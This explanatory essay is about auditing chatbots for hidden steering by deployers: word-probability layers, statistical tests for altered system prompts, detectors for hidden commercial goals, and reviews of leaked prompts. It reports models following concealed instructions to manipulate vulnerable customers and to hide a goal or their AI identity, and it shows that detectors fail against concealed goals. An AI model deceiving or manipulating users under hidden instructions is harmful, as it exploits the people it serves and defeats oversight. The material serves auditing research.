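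### Why answers can't identify the cause

In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls this the "Inference Attribution Problem" and proves that someone who sees only a system's output cannot solve it in general. The proof is simple and can be illustrated with two words.

Suppose a base model is equally likely to write "riot" or "massacre". Before it picks a word, software on the server multiplies the first probability by 1.8 and the second by 0.2:

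- "riot": 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9
- "massacre": 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

Another company trains a model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without any such software. Readers of either chatbot see "riot" nine times out of ten, and no one can tell the two systems apart by asking more questions. Two systems can match in this way for any set of word probabilities, as long as the base model gives a nonzero probability to every word that the altered system uses.

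System prompts, retrieved documents and fine-tuning can produce some of the same results. An audit can therefore show that the ministry's chatbot tends to use "riot", but not whether the ministry or the developer is responsible. Camargo offers no evidence that any major company secretly adjusts word probabilities, but the argument doesn't depend on such evidence because it is about what outsiders could fail to detect.

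The proof applies to an auditor who can only read answers. An auditor who can also change part of the system, or who has a trustworthy reference version of it, can rule out some explanations.

| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What could also explain it |
|---|---|---|
| the product and the same model without the deployer's settings | something the deployer added | a different version of the model |
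| the product with and without web search | the retrieved material | a change in how the model treats the question |
| the same question in two languages | training data in one language | instructions that apply to one language only |
| the product before and after a certain date | a change in the configuration | a model update, or news published in between |

The first comparison is the most useful for finding a deployer's layer. If the slant is just as strong in the reference version, it more likely comes from the underlying model. If it appears only in the ministry's version, the ministry probably added it, although the teacher still can't tell whether it did so through the prompt, the source list or fine-tuning. The New York Times could find out more about Grok because xAI had published its prompts.

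### Testing for a changed prompt

Statistical tests can show whether two systems are running the same prompt. Levin and colleagues developed one in 2025 to catch people using a stolen prompt, and Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted it to look for ideological steering. It works in four steps:

1. Ask both systems the same questions several times.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
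3. Average the lists for each system and measure how similar the two averages are.
4. Shuffle the answers to each question between the two groups many times, and measure the similarity again after each shuffle.

If the systems are the same, shuffling should make little difference. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce averages at least as far apart as the unshuffled ones, researchers conclude that the prompts differ.

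Kröger and Barkett tried this on pairs of prompts, most of which differed by an added religious or political slant. Some of the political prompts told the model that it believed in a conspiracy theory and should not mention this, and the test questions were about politics in general. The test was right 95 to 100 percent of the time. In its weakest results, for religious slants in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it missed 4 of 77 changed prompts and gave a false alarm for 1 of 23 unchanged ones. It also worked when the researchers added a conservative Christian worldview to Grok 4's published prompt, which is much longer.

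An auditor could use the test to watch a chatbot over time, but it wouldn't detect a slant that was already there when monitoring began, because the starting sample would contain it too. The auditor could also check whether a company uses the prompt it has published, by running the same model with that prompt and comparing its answers with those of the live product. A mismatch might only mean that the live product runs a newer version of the model.

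The test is also too sensitive to be conclusive. Even typing errors in a prompt can set it off, so someone still has to read the answers to find out whether a change is political. With a 5 percent threshold, weekly checks on a chatbot that never changed would produce two or three false alarms a year. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so they don't know how well the test would detect a new source list or fine-tuning.

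### Detecting a hidden goal in one conversation

A parent who has saved a single exchange has nothing to compare it with. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an auditor can learn from one conversation with a company's assistant. In its example, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund in all 20 trials. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

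The researchers built 540 situations of this kind and collected 619,600 replies from 15 models. They first recorded which option each model preferred, then instructed it to promote the other one. Fourteen models followed the instruction. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the assigned option in at most 2.1 percent of replies, so a deployer can't count on every model to follow such instructions.

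They then trained software to separate replies that exploited a customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Detector | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| general-purpose models asked to judge | 62% at most, on average |
| trained software, reply only | 79% |
| trained software, reply and customer's message | 83% |

The errors were unevenly distributed. When customers had disclosed a real vulnerability, the software missed between 14 and 30 percent of exploitative replies, depending on the vulnerability and the group of models. Jiang and colleagues suggest that comforting and manipulative sentences may share most of their words.

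False alarms would be a bigger problem in everyday use than in the test sets, where half the replies were exploitative. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 sales replies are exploitative and the software is right 79 percent of the time about each kind. It would correctly flag 79 replies and wrongly flag 2,079, so fewer than 4 percent of its flags would be correct. A flag could justify a closer look at a company, but it would be poor grounds for an accusation.

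Exploitation alone doesn't prove that the company wanted it, since models sometimes push an option without being told to. The researchers also tested whether software could tell replies written under a company's goal from those written without one. The score was how often the software ranked a random reply written under a goal above a random reply written without one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Software trained on replies with openly stated goals scored about 94 percent on similar replies from new models. When the company had told the assistant to hide its goal and sound neutral, the score fell to 53 percent. Two people who judged 50 such replies were right 56 and 66 percent of the time.

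Training the software on several styles of instruction, including hidden goals, raised the score from 53 to 84 percent. But an auditor can't anticipate every style. When the company told the assistant to give only plain facts, software trained on open goals scored 48 percent, no better than chance. That style is the closest in the study to the ministry's answer about Port Ansel, which also consists of plain facts. The comparison is loose, because the study used invented choices between two options and had no political subjects or source lists.

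Jiang and colleagues propose that platforms make companies register the commercial goals they give their assistants. An auditor could then look up a goal instead of guessing it. A register for chatbots that answer political questions could also list approved statements and permitted sources, though it would work only if someone checked the entries.

### Letting an auditor read the prompt

The full text of a prompt can settle questions that the product's answers leave open. Some prompts become public because the company publishes them or they leak, but a leaked copy may be incomplete or out of date. In *AISPA*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gathered prompts for 88 commercial products from public collections and compared copies from different collections to check that they were genuine.

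Researchers reviewed 3,249 instructions from 88 products against eight criteria, including truthfulness, respect for users' choices, and fairness and neutrality. A language model suggested labels, trained reviewers screened them, and all three experts had to agree before an instruction was called problematic. Thirty-four products (38.6 percent) had at least one problematic instruction. One of these instructions barred the model from ever saying it was an AI. All but one of the products also had instructions that protect users, but only 21 had protections under all eight criteria.

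Many products had problematic instructions in their prompts, but each prompt contained few of them. They accounted for 74 of the 2,420 labels in the final set. Political instructions were often not labeled problematic. The experts placed some of them, such as directions to avoid "woke" answers, in a grey area between legitimate design and potential harm, so even people who can read the whole prompt may disagree about whether it is slanted.

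The comparison between companies needs some caution. Products whose prompts have leaked or been published aren't a random sample. An Anthropic model suggested the first labels, and Anthropic's products scored best, although people checked every label. Counting protective instructions also favours long prompts.

Lin and colleagues want independent auditors to review prompts confidentially before a product launches. A product that met the standard would get a public certificate, and one that failed would get a report on what to fix. This would address much of the case for keeping prompts secret. The public would have to trust the auditor, though, so a ministry shouldn't be able to pick an auditor that depends on the ministry for work.

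A certificate could be out of date within a day if the deployer changed the prompt. Camargo describes a remedy called attestation, in which the server running the chatbot would produce a signed record with the time and a digital fingerprint of the model, its settings and its filters. Changing any of these would change the fingerprint, so the auditor could see that the live system no longer matched the approved one. Attestation would show which configuration was running, but someone would still have to judge whether it was fair.

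A useful audit of a truth layer would cover the permitted sources, the ranking rules, the output filter and any examples used in fine-tuning, as well as the prompt. If the audit covered only the prompt, the ministry could delete the line about the "riot" and pass, while its chatbot still drew only on documents that leave out the burial register.
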